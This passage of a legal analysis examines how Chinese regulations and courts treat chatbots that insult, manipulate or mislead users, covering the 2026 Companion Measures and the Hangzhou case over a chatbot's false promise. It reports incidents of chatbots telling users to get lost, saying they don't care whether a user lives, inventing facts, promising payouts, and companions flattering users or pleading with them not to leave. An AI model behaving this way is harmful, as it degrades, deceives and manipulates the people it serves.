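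The first route can be more expensive. The Cybersecurity Law punishes companies that neglect their duties to protect networks or report incidents. Before its recent amendment, a first breach without harmful consequences led to a correction order and a warning. A company that refused to correct the problem, or whose breach endangered network security, faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the manager directly responsible faced one of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. The Beijing police's guidelines also applied these higher penalties to a company that broke the rules again after officials had demanded a correction.

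The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, the day before Jianghan's post. It raised fines, so the older amounts show how penalties escalate but not what a company would pay today. It also added a general article on AI, which supports research and calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring. The amendment did not make rudeness a cybersecurity offence, so Tencent would face these fines only if an insult exposed a separate breach, such as poor network security or a failure to act on prohibited content.

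Repeat behaviour normally justifies a heavier penalty, but under the approach in the Beijing guidelines, an official demand has to come first. A company's own promise to fix the model does not have the same effect. Yuanbao's second insult looks like a repeat of this kind, though there is no public sign of an official demand after the January insult.

### Which failures the 2026 campaign punished

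The CAC's 2026 campaign against AI abuses shows how officials use these powers in practice. The first phase concentrated on AI products and the companies behind them, and the second on people who misused AI. The figures come from the CAC's July notice and its September notice:

| | First phase, from April 2026 | Second phase, to early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak safety checks and filters, data poisoning, missing AI labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
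| Websites, apps and other products acted against | More than 14,000, including AI agents | More than 2,400 |
| Accounts acted against | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents the September figures as results of the campaign without separating its phases. The first phase had already removed more content than these figures show, so they must cover only the second.

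The first phase is more relevant to Tencent's position because it examined providers. It targeted unfiled models, even those that had never given a bad answer, but did not expressly target filed models that insulted their users. Missing filings and labels are also much easier to prove than rare abuse. An official can look up a filing number in minutes, but would need logs and repeated tests to show that a chatbot is abusive once in 100,000 replies.

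App stores have made these formal requirements harder to avoid. Huawei added a check of generative AI filings and labels to its store, and according to the September notice, it and other phone makers were retesting apps already on sale. A provider without a filing can therefore lose access to customers before it pays any fine. There is no sign of a similar check for chatbots that abuse their users.

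Data poisoning normally means deliberately planting material in data so that a model will repeat it. Ordinary rudeness in a forum is different, so the theory that Yuanbao learned its insults from programmers' notes does not describe data poisoning in this sense. Nobody has shown that either insult came from deliberate manipulation.

In the September cases of pornographic AI characters, operators that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Article 21 allows fines only where another law provides for them. Laws on pornography do, so officials can fine a provider for a sexually explicit character but only warn it for an unreliable one.

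None of the CAC's published targets or examples was a chatbot that insulted an adult user, made a false promise or refused a reasonable request. This does not prove that officials ignored hostile chatbots, because the CAC has not broken down the 14,000 products by type of violation, and some may have had several faults.

Some of the corrections could reduce behavioural failures anyway. In Zhejiang, the CAC's local office had companies improve their models' grasp of meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check that old faults have not returned. A company that included past insults in those tests could check directly whether its repair had worked. Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, built a system to review conversations in which the user's intention reverses over several turns. A test for Yuanbao's fault would also have to examine longer exchanges,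 but Zhipu's system seems designed to catch users who gradually steer a model towards prohibited content, not users whose intention stays the same, such as a man who keeps asking for a better New Year card.

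## The stricter rules for companion chatbots

China has one set of rules that directly forbids a chatbot to abuse its user, the 2026 Companion Measures. The CAC and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services such as virtual friends and partners, whose providers must also follow the 2023 Interim Measures.

### Verbal abuse as a named violation

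Article 8 lists what a provider of a companion service must not do. Besides the usual prohibited content, it includes three kinds of behaviour towards the user:

- generating content that harms the user's dignity and mental health, such as verbal abuse
- flattering the user excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging the user's real relationships
- using emotional manipulation or similar means to induce unreasonable decisions that harm the user's lawful rights and interests

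The ban on verbal abuse removes several difficulties that Jianghan's case raises under the 2023 rules. An official no longer has to decide whether a user is one of the "others" whom a chatbot must not insult, because the clause names the user as the victim. The ban also applies even if nobody else saw the message. The clause mentions dignity, which fits contempt better than reputation does. The ban imposes a duty of result, so a provider can't defend itself by showing it took sensible precautions.

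The Measures are less clear about how bad the abuse must be. They do not define the Chinese term, *yuyan baoli*, which literally means "language violence" and sounds harsher than rudeness. The wording reported in Economic Information Daily's *New Rules on Human-Like AI Interaction Take Effect* (2026) joins dignity and mental health with "and", so a strict reader could require harm to both. Two contemptuous remarks may offend someone's dignity without affecting their mental health. The wording also uses the verb "harm", whereas Article 4(4) of the 2023 Interim Measures uses "endanger", which may require only a risk.

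A regulator could reply that the clause describes a type of content and doesn't require proof of injury in each case. That reading is convincing for persistent abuse, but the provider would still have a reasonable defence if the chatbot said "get lost" once.

The ban on excessive flattery deals with the opposite fault. The concern, as Duan and colleagues explain it, is that a companion that is always patient and positive may change what people expect of one another and weaken their social skills. Developers therefore have to make a companion less agreeable without making it unkind. China Newsweek's *"Borderline" Content, Ended Overnight* (2026) describes a user, Wu Han, who had talked since October 2024 to a "gentle older sister" she had created. In April 2026 the character's tone turned cold. When Wu asked for a hug, it replied that she was too young for that sort of thing. She guessed that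 the platform had begun adjusting its characters. If she was right, the change that seemed erratic to her was an attempt to comply with the new rules, and Article 8 does not prohibit coldness.

### Which chatbots count as companions

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. This includes emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are excluded only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction, so calling a companion chatbot a work assistant does not exempt it.

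The Measures do not define "emotional interaction". Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, suggest four signs of it, which need not all be present. Their test has no legal force, but it helps to separate three situations in which a chatbot might tell its user to get lost:

| Sign | Yuanbao's coding session | A companion character | A general assistant used daily for comfort |
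|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing interaction with the same user | Several exchanges about one task | Yes, often for months | Yes |
| Replies shaped by the user's history or preferences | Shaped mainly by the code | Yes | If the assistant has a memory |
| Emotional response beyond the task | No | Yes | Yes, when the user seeks it |
| A purpose other than completing a task | No | Yes | For this user, but not for the product as a whole |

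The companion chatbot rules would not cover the coding insult even if it happened today. Jianghan exchanged several messages with Yuanbao, but they were about an emoji feature, and the length of a conversation doesn't make it emotional. The 2023 Interim Measures would still apply, with the same uncertainties.

The same words from a companion character would fall within the Measures. They would also be more likely to cause harm, because the user may have confided in the character for months. Context would determine whether they amounted to verbal abuse. A user might have asked for a sharp-tongued character and enjoy being teased. Article 8 has no exception for consent, but it would be hard to show that such a user had suffered harm. The provider's position would be much worse if the character belittled a user who had asked it to stop.

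General assistants are harder to classify. Cheng Lu, another user in China Newsweek's report, spent about a year and a half confiding in a chatbot that a fan had modelled on a television character. She asked it about her health, her finances and whether to buy a bottle of water before an exam. She used it inside Doubao, a general assistant from ByteDance, but it probably counted as a companion service because the character had a fixed personality and an emotional role.

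It is unclear whether the Measures apply when someone seeks the same comfort every evening from the ordinary assistant, with no added character. They may apply because the user receives emotional support over a long period, and the exclusion for work assistants no longer applies once a service involves sustained emotional interaction. But Article 2 describes a service that simulates a human personality, and the provider may have designed only a polite tool. Science and Technology Daily's *Human-Like AI Services Must Not Cross Red Lines* (2026) quotes Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, who identifies long-term memory and an assigned character as the features most likely to create lasting emotional interaction. An assistant with neither is probably outside the Measures, however much one user relies on it. A provider that adds both would find it hard to argue that its product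 is still only a tool.

Dong and Wang would reduce providers' legal risk by limiting the Measures to services whose main function or feature is to build or maintain an emotional relationship. That would give companies a clearer rule, but it would leave out people who become attached to a product sold for other purposes.

### What changed from the December 2025 draft

The CAC's first draft, published on 27 December 2025, covered emotional interaction without requiring it to be sustained, and had no list of excluded services. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said it was critical whether the rules would cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text is narrower but adds fines. The draft's wording comes from the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, and the final wording from City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation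 of the Measures (2026).

| | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction by a service that simulates human traits | Sustained emotional interaction only, with a list of excluded services |
| False promises | Banned if they seriously affect the user's behaviour or damage relationships | No separate ban |
| User who declares an intention of suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes, but not necessarily through a human operator |
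| Major safety risks | Restrict or stop the service, keep records and report to the authorities | Restrict or stop the service and keep records |
| Fines under the Measures themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The draft could more easily have covered an ordinary assistant that someone uses for comfort. Even so, Geopolitechs found it unclear whether general chatbots provided "emotional interaction", and Jia and Long asked whether the rules excluded purely informational conversations. The final Article 2 does exclude question answering that involves no lasting emotional element.

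The ban on false promises would probably not have helped Liang, whose chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan if its information about a university was wrong, because a question about a campus is hardly an emotional interaction. He would also have had to show that the promise seriously affected his behaviour. But its deletion matters for users of companion chatbots. If a virtual partner falsely promises to refund a subscription, the user now has to argue that the promise was a form of manipulation, or rely on contract and consumer law.

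The CAC also dropped the duty to report major risks, so a provider could break Article 8 through a chatbot's verbal abuse and have no clear duty to tell the authorities promptly. Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures still requires companion providers to report illegal content, but a ban in a departmental rule such as the 2026 Companion Measures does not by itself make verbal abuse illegal content.

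### Correcting the companion and helping its user

Article 10 requires providers to monitor their services for safety, assess the risks, and promptly find and correct deviations. Unlike the duty to correct a model under the 2023 rules, this duty applies even when there is no illegal content. A provider may therefore have to fix a companion chatbot that turns hostile or becomes confused about who its user is.

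The translations differ on what counts as a deviation. City-Yuwa's Japanese wording means "systematic error", which suggests a recurring fault. Geopolitechs translated the matching duty in the draft as correcting "system deviations", which could include a single strange reply. Tencent's description of its chatbot's insult as a "low-probability anomaly" would be a better defence under the Japanese wording. A provider has to search its logs to find out whether a fault recurs, so it should investigate under either wording.

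Developers may want to repair a companion by training it on the conversations that went wrong. The draft would have required separate consent before they used any interaction data for training, unless a law or regulation provided otherwise. Geopolitechs thought this would make such data almost impossible to obtain. The final Article 16 narrows the requirement to sensitive personal information. This still restricts developers substantially, because people often tell companions about their health.

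Article 13 sets out what providers must do when users are in distress. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must promptly generate calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to self-harm or attempt suicide, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must step in with assistance and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires providers to collect the necessary contact details when users register.

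A reply such as Copilot's "I don't care if you live or die" could therefore put a companion provider in breach twice, once for the abuse and once for failing to calm a user in crisis. The second breach would depend on whether the provider had noticed the crisis. Article 13 also requires providers to protect privacy while they watch for signs of danger, but it does not specify how to do both when those signs appear in an intimate conversation.

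Some of the other duties limit manipulation. A provider must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan refers to foreign research on chatbots that make users feel guilty for ending a conversation. Article 19 forbids obstructing an exit by prolonging the interaction, so a companion that pleads with its user to stay could breach it even without proof of emotional harm.

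Article 21 of the 2026 Companion Measures gives users and the public a right to complain in much the same terms as Article 15 of the 2023 Interim Measures, and neither article sets a maximum response time. However, the Companion Measures make complaints harder for a provider to ignore, because its safety assessment must cover how it handles them.

### Assessments, suspensions and fines

Under Article 22, a provider must assess a companion service and send the report to the provincial CAC office when any of these events occurs:

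- it launches the service or adds a companion function to an existing product
- new technology causes a major change in the service
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- safety risks arise that may affect national security, the public interest or similar concerns
- the CAC or another responsible authority requires an assessment

A new companion service needs an assessment at launch even if it has only ten users. The user thresholds therefore matter more for services that were already running when the Measures took effect, or that have grown since their first assessment. Article 22 does not specify whether a large assistant with a small companion function should count all its users or only those who use that function.

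Article 23 lists what the assessment must examine, including training data, help for users in extreme situations, protection of children and older people, complaints, and the correction of major problems. The provincial office reviews the reports every year and can inspect a provider on site. Verbal abuse is not a separate item on the list, and there is no required number of test conversations or maximum rate of hostile replies. Complaints could reveal an abusive companion chatbot, but a provider might report on every required subject without testing for abuse.

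Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to take measures such as restricting functions or stopping the service for users, and to keep the relevant records. The Measures do not define "major". A fault that made a companion encourage self-harm would surely qualify, but a single insult would not. The record-keeping duty goes further than the 2023 Interim Measures and could help users who later bring claims.

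Article 29 allows officials to hold a regulatory interview with the provider's legal representative or main manager when they find a relatively large risk or a safety incident. The provider must then take the corrective measures officials require.

The penalties in Article 30 follow the same steps as those in Article 21 of the 2023 Interim Measures, from a warning to an order to stop the service, but officials can also require measures such as a pause in new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, they can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and has harmful consequences.

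Ordinary verbal abuse would most likely lead to a warning and an order to correct it. It is uncertain whether serious psychological injury alone could justify the highest fine, 200,000 yuan. That fine is small in any case, since it comes to two yuan per user for a service with 100,000 monthly users. Losing new registrations or the whole service would cost a company far more.

Article 25 requires app stores to check a companion app's assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. However, Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures are unlikely to cover providers based abroad, because the text does not mention such providers, unlike the 2023 Interim Measures.

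### Why Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdrew their characters

Three of China's best-known assistants removed their companion-like functions around the time the Measures took effect. Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen called these functions "agents". The word often means software that carries out tasks, but here it also covered tutors, role-playing characters and virtual partners with a fixed personality and way of speaking.

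Yuanbao closed its agent feature on 30 June, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *The Transformation of Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reported that Qwen planned to disable its human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its remaining agent functions by 15 July. Doubao chose 15 July to close its agents and gave users until 15 October to view their data. On the afternoon of 15 July, reporters for the Beijing News's *Goodbye to "Cyber Lovers"?* (2026) could still open recommended agents in Doubao and Qwen, but Doubao no longer let them create new ones. Doubao's agent tab was gone by the evening.

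Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason and did not cite the Measures. The dates suggest a connection, but the Measures did not require a general shutdown because they ban virtual partners only for minors.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the platforms feared an agent that started as a tool might acquire an emotional memory and become a companion. In Zhang's account, they had too many agents to check each one, so it was safer to close the whole feature. Tian Feng, a technology commentator, thought that large companies already moving towards paid work tools had little reason to accept responsibility for large numbers of user-created characters. Both explanations are plausible, and if Tian is right, the closures were partly a business decision.

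The closures hurt some users. Yang Shuming, whom China Newsweek also interviewed, had used an agent to imitate the voice and personality of her boyfriend, who died in a car accident in late June. Four days after she finished it, she learned that the feature would close, and felt that she had lost him again. Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to let users copy their chat records, but Qwen was due to close its human-like agents five days before that duty began. Its users had to rely on the older right to request a copy of their personal information.

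The closures also made the three assistants' ordinary chats more likely to fall outside the 2026 Companion Measures, because the assistants now offer fewer characters and less emotional role-play. Someone who still turns to the standard Doubao assistant for comfort may have lost the protection of Article 13 as well as a favourite character.

### Enforcement since July

Officials had begun to act against companion apps before the Measures took effect. In late April and early May, Southern Metropolis Daily tested several apps and found sexualised characters, youth modes that anyone could skip and pressure to pay for intimate scenes. By 28 May, the local internet office in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had pressed one of the apps, EchoMe, to leave the app stores and correct its problems. EchoMe had not returned to the stores by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service from 21 May and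 later limited users under 18 to English practice or emotional guidance.

Compliance was uneven after 15 July. The newspaper found that an app called Miaowu Xiaoshouji had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. Southern Metropolis Daily's follow-up report, *AI Companion Abuses, Continued* (2026), describes a four-month campaign to protect minors that the CAC announced on 20 July. The campaign's targets include AI apps whose characters produce suggestive or vulgar content. The targets described in the report do not include companions that are cruel to adults.

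Tian said that Shanghai's internet office had removed 14,000 agents for breaking the rules. That figure may be unreliable, because the CAC gave almost the same total for all AI products that authorities acted against nationwide in the first phase of its 2026 campaign.

Officials are not known to have fined anyone under Article 30, though it is unclear whether they relied on it in the September cases involving pornographic AI characters. There is also no known case of officials punishing verbal abuse under Article 8, so it is untested how severe abuse must be for the article to apply.

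Companion services still exist, and the CAC's autumn filings include one. The robot maker UBTech has announced human-like companion robots for adults, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. It told Southern Metropolis Daily that it treats the Measures as its minimum standard and that the robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". That description would not take the robots outside Article 2 if they provided sustained emotional interaction.

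### The case for the rules and the objections

Supporters of the Measures argue that a companion chatbot can harm its user without producing anything on the older lists of prohibited content. Xin describes people confiding in a chatbot that affirms whatever they tell it, and losing the correction that real relationships provide. Dong and Wang cite reports from June 2025 that AI chat apps had led a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. They also cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which flattering replies made people less willing to repair their relationships. The experiment supports a ban on excessive flattery, but it measured short-term intentions and cannot show how years with a companion affect someone.

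Official media also rely on a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. The survey does not show that chatbots caused this preference, since lonely children may be more likely to seek them out.

Most critics accept the need for rules but say these are too vague. Zhang considers the hardest problem to be deciding when a provider should intervene. The Measures give no measurable test for when a companion is inducing addiction, or when a user's emotions are extreme enough to require help. A provider that acts too early may alert a relative to a private conversation about a bad day, while one that waits too long may miss a suicide risk. Exact numerical limits would be easier to follow, but a user could be in danger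 after ten minutes or fine after three hours. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute has called for more detailed supervision and supporting standards, which could give providers worked examples without setting one limit for everyone.

Dong and Wang add that the Measures do not distinguish companies that run companions from those that supply the underlying models. The draft defined "provider", but the final text dropped the definition. If a companion insults its user, the fault may lie in the model's training or in the character that the app developer wrote. Dong and Wang would make the operator mainly responsible and hold the supplier liable according to what it knew and could control. This seems fair, because a supplier may not know that a customer has built a companion on its model. Their proposal would work only if the companies shared enough records to trace the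 fault.

Dong and Wang also object that the special protections depend on age. Children and older people have their own articles, while a depressed 30-year-old is covered only by the general duty in Article 13. They propose that providers assess users' mental vulnerability before opening the most immersive features, much as financial firms check whether an investment suits a customer. Providers could not use the results for advertising or pricing, and normally could not use them to exclude anyone. They would still collect sensitive psychological information from people who might never need help, and a user in distress could avoid the extra safeguards by giving false answers.

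## Claiming compensation in Chinese courts

A regulator can order a provider to fix its chatbot, but a user whom the chatbot insulted or misled has to sue to get compensation. The leading Chinese judgment so far concerns Liang, who got wrong information about a university campus from a chatbot. The court's reasoning also affects what Jianghan could claim for an insult.

### The lawsuit over a university campus

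Liang registered with the app in March 2025 and accepted its user agreement. On 29 June he asked about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, and the chatbot described a campus that the college does not have. Huanqiu's *"If the Content Is Wrong, I Will Pay You 100,000 Yuan"* reports that Liang, the brother of a university applicant, called the chatbot a liar. The chatbot stood by its answer, offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong, and told him he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes.

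Liang followed the advice and sued on 25 July. He argued that he had missed a chance to apply and lost time and money because of the false answer, and that the company had promised to pay. The company replied that the model's words were not the company's own declaration, that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was in effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG gives a later date for the decision, January 2026. The full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026. The most detailed public account of the reasoning is in the People's Court Daily, the Supreme People's Court's newspaper.

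### Why the promise did not bind the company

Under Chinese law, a promise is binding only if it expresses the intention of a person or organisation. The court held that an AI system is neither, so the chatbot could not promise anything on its own account. That left the possibility that its words counted as the company's promise, since businesses make contracts through software every day. The court rejected this for four reasons:

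- The chatbot could not be the company's messenger, agent or representative, because it has no legal personality.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
- Social attitudes and business practice did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

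The second and fourth reasons depend on the facts, so companies may still be bound by some of their chatbots' promises under the judgment. If a shop sets up a chatbot to approve refunds, it is using the model to communicate its decisions, and a customer could reasonably rely on the answer. A general assistant is different. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a security guard whose chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a signing date. He would probably lose too under the Hangzhou court's reasoning.

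### Fault and the three duties

Liang's other argument was that the false answer itself had wronged him. If the chatbot were a product, he would have had to prove that a defect had harmed him, but not that the company was careless. The court held that the chatbot was a service. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, report that the judges saw no specific purpose or workable quality standard to test it against. The judges added that its content is not normally highly dangerous, that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. They therefore applied Article 1165 of the Civil Code, under which a person who harms someone else's rights through fault must pay.

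The court then looked at what Liang said he had lost. A missed application and the cost of checking facts are purely economic losses. They do not involve a right such as property or reputation, which the law protects against everyone. The court therefore would not treat the harm itself as a sign that the company had acted unlawfully, and asked whether the company had breached a duty of care. It distinguished three duties:

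| Duty | In Liang's case | Applied to Yuanbao's "get lost" |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly review toxic, harmful or illegal content | Not breached, because ordinary wrong information is not illegal content | Decisive if the insult is illegal content |
| Warn users prominently about the service's limits | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen | Little use to Tencent, since a warning about accuracy does not cover abuse |
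| Use the industry's normal technical measures to make the service reliable | Retrieval-augmented generation, several layers of safeguards, and completed filing and assessment | Depends on what comparable providers do to prevent abuse |

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The on-screen notice told users that the content was "for reference only" and to check it carefully, according to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao.

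The second and third duties become stricter as the stakes rise. A provider must give timely warnings when a professional question affects someone's safety or property. CTILS adds that services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special protective measures.

Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. He gave no evidence that he had missed an application or spent extra money, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision. He had noticed the mistake himself during the conversation. A student who missed a deadline because of a chatbot would have a much stronger claim.

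### Whether an insult is the provider's own act

The ruling on the promise does not prevent a claim over an insult, because a claim for harm requires only wrongful conduct, not the intention to be bound that a promise requires. In *On Generative Artificial Intelligence's Tort Liability for Infringement of Right to Reputation* (2026), Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues that the output is the provider's own act because the provider shapes each answer through its choice of data, algorithms and model, and the law already makes it responsible for controlling them.

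This matters because the Civil Code protects platforms that merely carry other people's content. Such a platform is normally liable only if it knew or should have known about the wrong, or failed to act after a complaint. If Tencent had that protection, Jianghan could do little about an insult that had already reached him. Cheng Xiao would deny chatbot providers this protection. He notes that Xu objects to treating providers as publishers of content, because they control their output less than an ordinary publisher does.

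Even if the insult is Tencent's act, Jianghan must prove that Tencent was at fault to obtain damages. In his comment on the Hangzhou judgment, Cheng Xiao described the first duty as one of result, meaning that a provider that generates illegal content is automatically at fault. His later article treats the statutory duties as duties of effort, which a provider can fulfil even if a bad answer gets through. The later view fits a fault rule better. Under the earlier view, the outcome would depend mostly on whether "get lost" is illegal or merely rude.

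If the insult is merely rude, Jianghan has to rely on the duty to use normal technical measures. That standard is easy to meet if no comparable company tests for unprovoked abuse in long coding sessions, because Tencent can then say that it did what everyone else does. A court could still find that normal practice was inadequate, but the Hangzhou judgment offers little support for that.

The man in Xi'an who received the New Year obscenity has a better argument, because Tencent had known for 45 days that Yuanbao could abuse a user without provocation. Cheng Xiao argues that a provider acts intentionally if it knows that its model's design will produce defamatory statements and does nothing. Tencent promised a repair, so the parties would dispute whether it did enough, and the man would find carelessness easier to prove than intent.

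### Reputation and dignity

The Civil Code defines reputation as society's opinion of a person, so Cheng Xiao argues that a chatbot's output harms someone's reputation only if at least one third party learns of it. He rejects Xu's view of a chatbot as a public setting, because answers vary with the user and the prompt and developers keep changing their models. He therefore thinks it is not enough that someone else might see the same output. He would make an exception where others probably could obtain it, for instance because the target is a well-known public figure.

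In Cheng Xiao's view, a user who spreads an output about himself is responsible for the resulting harm to his reputation. Jianghan posted the insults himself, so on this view he has no reputation claim.

A Beijing Internet Court case shows how an audience changes the result. A man used AI to turn the profile photo of the plaintiff, a fellow chat-group member, into a sexualised cartoon and posted it in the group. Other members recognised the plaintiff and made vulgar comments, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, and the court found that the man had violated the plaintiff's image and reputation rights. He also sent the plaintiff more images privately, but according to Cheng Xiao, the finding on reputation concerned the picture posted in the group.

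A claim over a private insult therefore has to rest on dignity. Article 990 of the Civil Code protects personal interests that arise from human dignity, even where they fit none of the named rights. Because the interest is personal and not purely economic, the claim avoids one of the difficulties in Liang's case. A court would still have to find the insult serious enough. Two contemptuous replies about someone's code are close to the ordinary unpleasantness that people have to tolerate, but weeks of degrading abuse would not be.

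What the user asked for also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot to mock them has little basis for suing if it does. Jianghan's prompts contained no such request.

### What loss a user could prove

Article 1183 of the Civil Code allows compensation for emotional harm only if the harm is serious. Xu thinks that claims against chatbot providers will usually fail this test. Courts consider how badly the defendant behaved, how and where it acted, and the consequences. A provider is generally careless at most, and it delivers the output in a private conversation. Xu makes an exception for a provider that receives a complaint and then does nothing to prevent a repeat.

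Jianghan probably could not meet the test either. Nothing suggests that he needed medical treatment or that the insults disrupted his life. He might be able to prove only the reasonable costs of gathering evidence. A court could award him little or nothing for lost time, since he could have closed Yuanbao and used another tool.

A person in crisis might suffer far greater harm. If a chatbot told a suicidal user that it did not care whether they lived, and the user then attempted suicide, the claim would concern life and health. Medical bills would be easy to prove. Because the user was already in danger, it would be much harder to show that the reply caused the attempt, but a court could also expect the provider to have taken more care.

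A user who wants no money can ask a court to stop the violation. Cheng Xiao points out that Article 995 of the Civil Code requires neither fault nor loss for such an order. But the insult is already over, and no provider can guarantee that its model will never produce another. It would be more realistic for a court to order a specific repair than to order the provider to prevent all future rudeness.

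An apology is the most suitable remedy for a private insult. Xu would not normally order an AI provider to apologise, because he thinks a correction sent to the users who saw a false statement will repair the damage. A correction works when a chatbot invents a criminal record, but an insult such as "get lost" creates no false belief to correct. Tencent voluntarily apologised to Jianghan within a day, so he has already received much of what a successful lawsuit might have given him.

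### Consumer and contract claims

Article 27 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law forbids businesses from insulting or defaming consumers. It addresses the relationship between Tencent and Jianghan more directly than the rules on reputation do, and it does not mention an audience. If a business violates a consumer's dignity, the consumer can claim an apology and compensation, though compensation for emotional harm again requires the harm to be serious.

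No known judgment applies Article 27 to a chatbot. The article also bans businesses from searching customers' bodies and belongings, which suggests that legislators had shop staff and security guards in mind. Tencent could argue that an insult requires someone who intends to demean the customer. Cheng Xiao's view that the output is the provider's act does not fully answer this, because his own definition of an insult to reputation includes intent. The user could reply that the article protects customers, who are equally humiliated whether the words come from a clerk or a machine. That argument is reasonable, but a court would have to extend the usual meaning of "insult" to accept it.

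The consumer law also lets a customer claim three times the price for fraud, with a minimum of 500 yuan. A false promise from a chatbot would rarely qualify, because fraud requires deception by the business. The customer would have a much stronger claim if the company knew that its sales chatbot was offering discounts that did not exist and left it running.

A contract claim generally does not require proof of fault, because Article 577 of the Civil Code makes a party liable when its performance does not match the agreement. The court in Liang's case considered the chatbot's supposed promise and tort liability, but not whether the app had delivered the service described in its user agreement.

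The difficulty in a contract claim is showing what the provider agreed to deliver. User agreements typically include a warning that answers may be wrong, so one mistake is unlikely to be a breach. Warnings about abuse are less likely, and a user can argue that basic courtesy is an implied part of any assistant service. Useless answers may give the best contract claim, because someone who pays for a coding assistant that repeatedly refuses to write code is not receiving the main service.

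The sums would still be small. If a subscription costs 30 yuan a month and the assistant is unusable for a day, a proportionate refund is one yuan. A free user has no fee to recover. A user can recover larger losses, such as those from missing a deadline for paid work, only if the provider could have foreseen them when the contract was made. Under Article 996, a user can claim for emotional harm in a contract case only if the breach violated a personality right and the harm was serious.

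### Other rulings and the Supreme People's Court

Chinese courts do not have to follow the Hangzhou judgment, though the court published it as a model case. Most other rulings on harmful AI output concern copyright or people who misused a tool. In March 2026 a Beijing court ordered a user to apologise and pay compensation over AI-made videos that falsely claimed a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the court held that users must check AI-generated content before they publish it.

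Courts have also held providers liable. Jiang (2026), in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake endorsements. The case concerned unfair competition between businesses, and the conduct was not a rare accident.

Copyright judgments show more clearly how courts assess whether a provider took enough care. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable for copying a character called Medusa but cleared the AI platform. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the platform had a complaint mechanism and copyright clauses in its user agreement, and there was no evidence of fault. A working complaints channel can therefore protect a provider in court as well as satisfy the regulator.

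An earlier Hangzhou judgment, about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, is more favourable to users on the burden of proof. Under the passage that Cheng Xiao quotes, a court should find a provider at fault unless the provider can show that a comparable company would have struggled to spot the problem, or that its own measures matched current technology. If judges applied that approach to insults, Tencent would have to produce its test results.

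The Supreme People's Court has tried to leave developers room for mistakes. In its March 2026 work report, it said courts had correctly judged the "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, 2026). On 7 September it issued its first guidelines on AI disputes. The guidelines' 24 articles clarify fault, platform liability and the burden of proof, and draw on existing laws such as the Civil Code (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026).

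Under these guidelines, a provider may be liable if someone notifies it of infringing output and it fails to act in time, according to CADE Project's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*. Users who deliberately prompt a system to produce harmful infringing content may also be liable. Courts can grant an injunction where waiting would risk serious and irreversible harm, for example when a digitally altered face is used to spread false sexual claims. The notice rule would help the victim of a false statement that a chatbot keeps repeating, but it would do much less for someone the chatbot insulted once.

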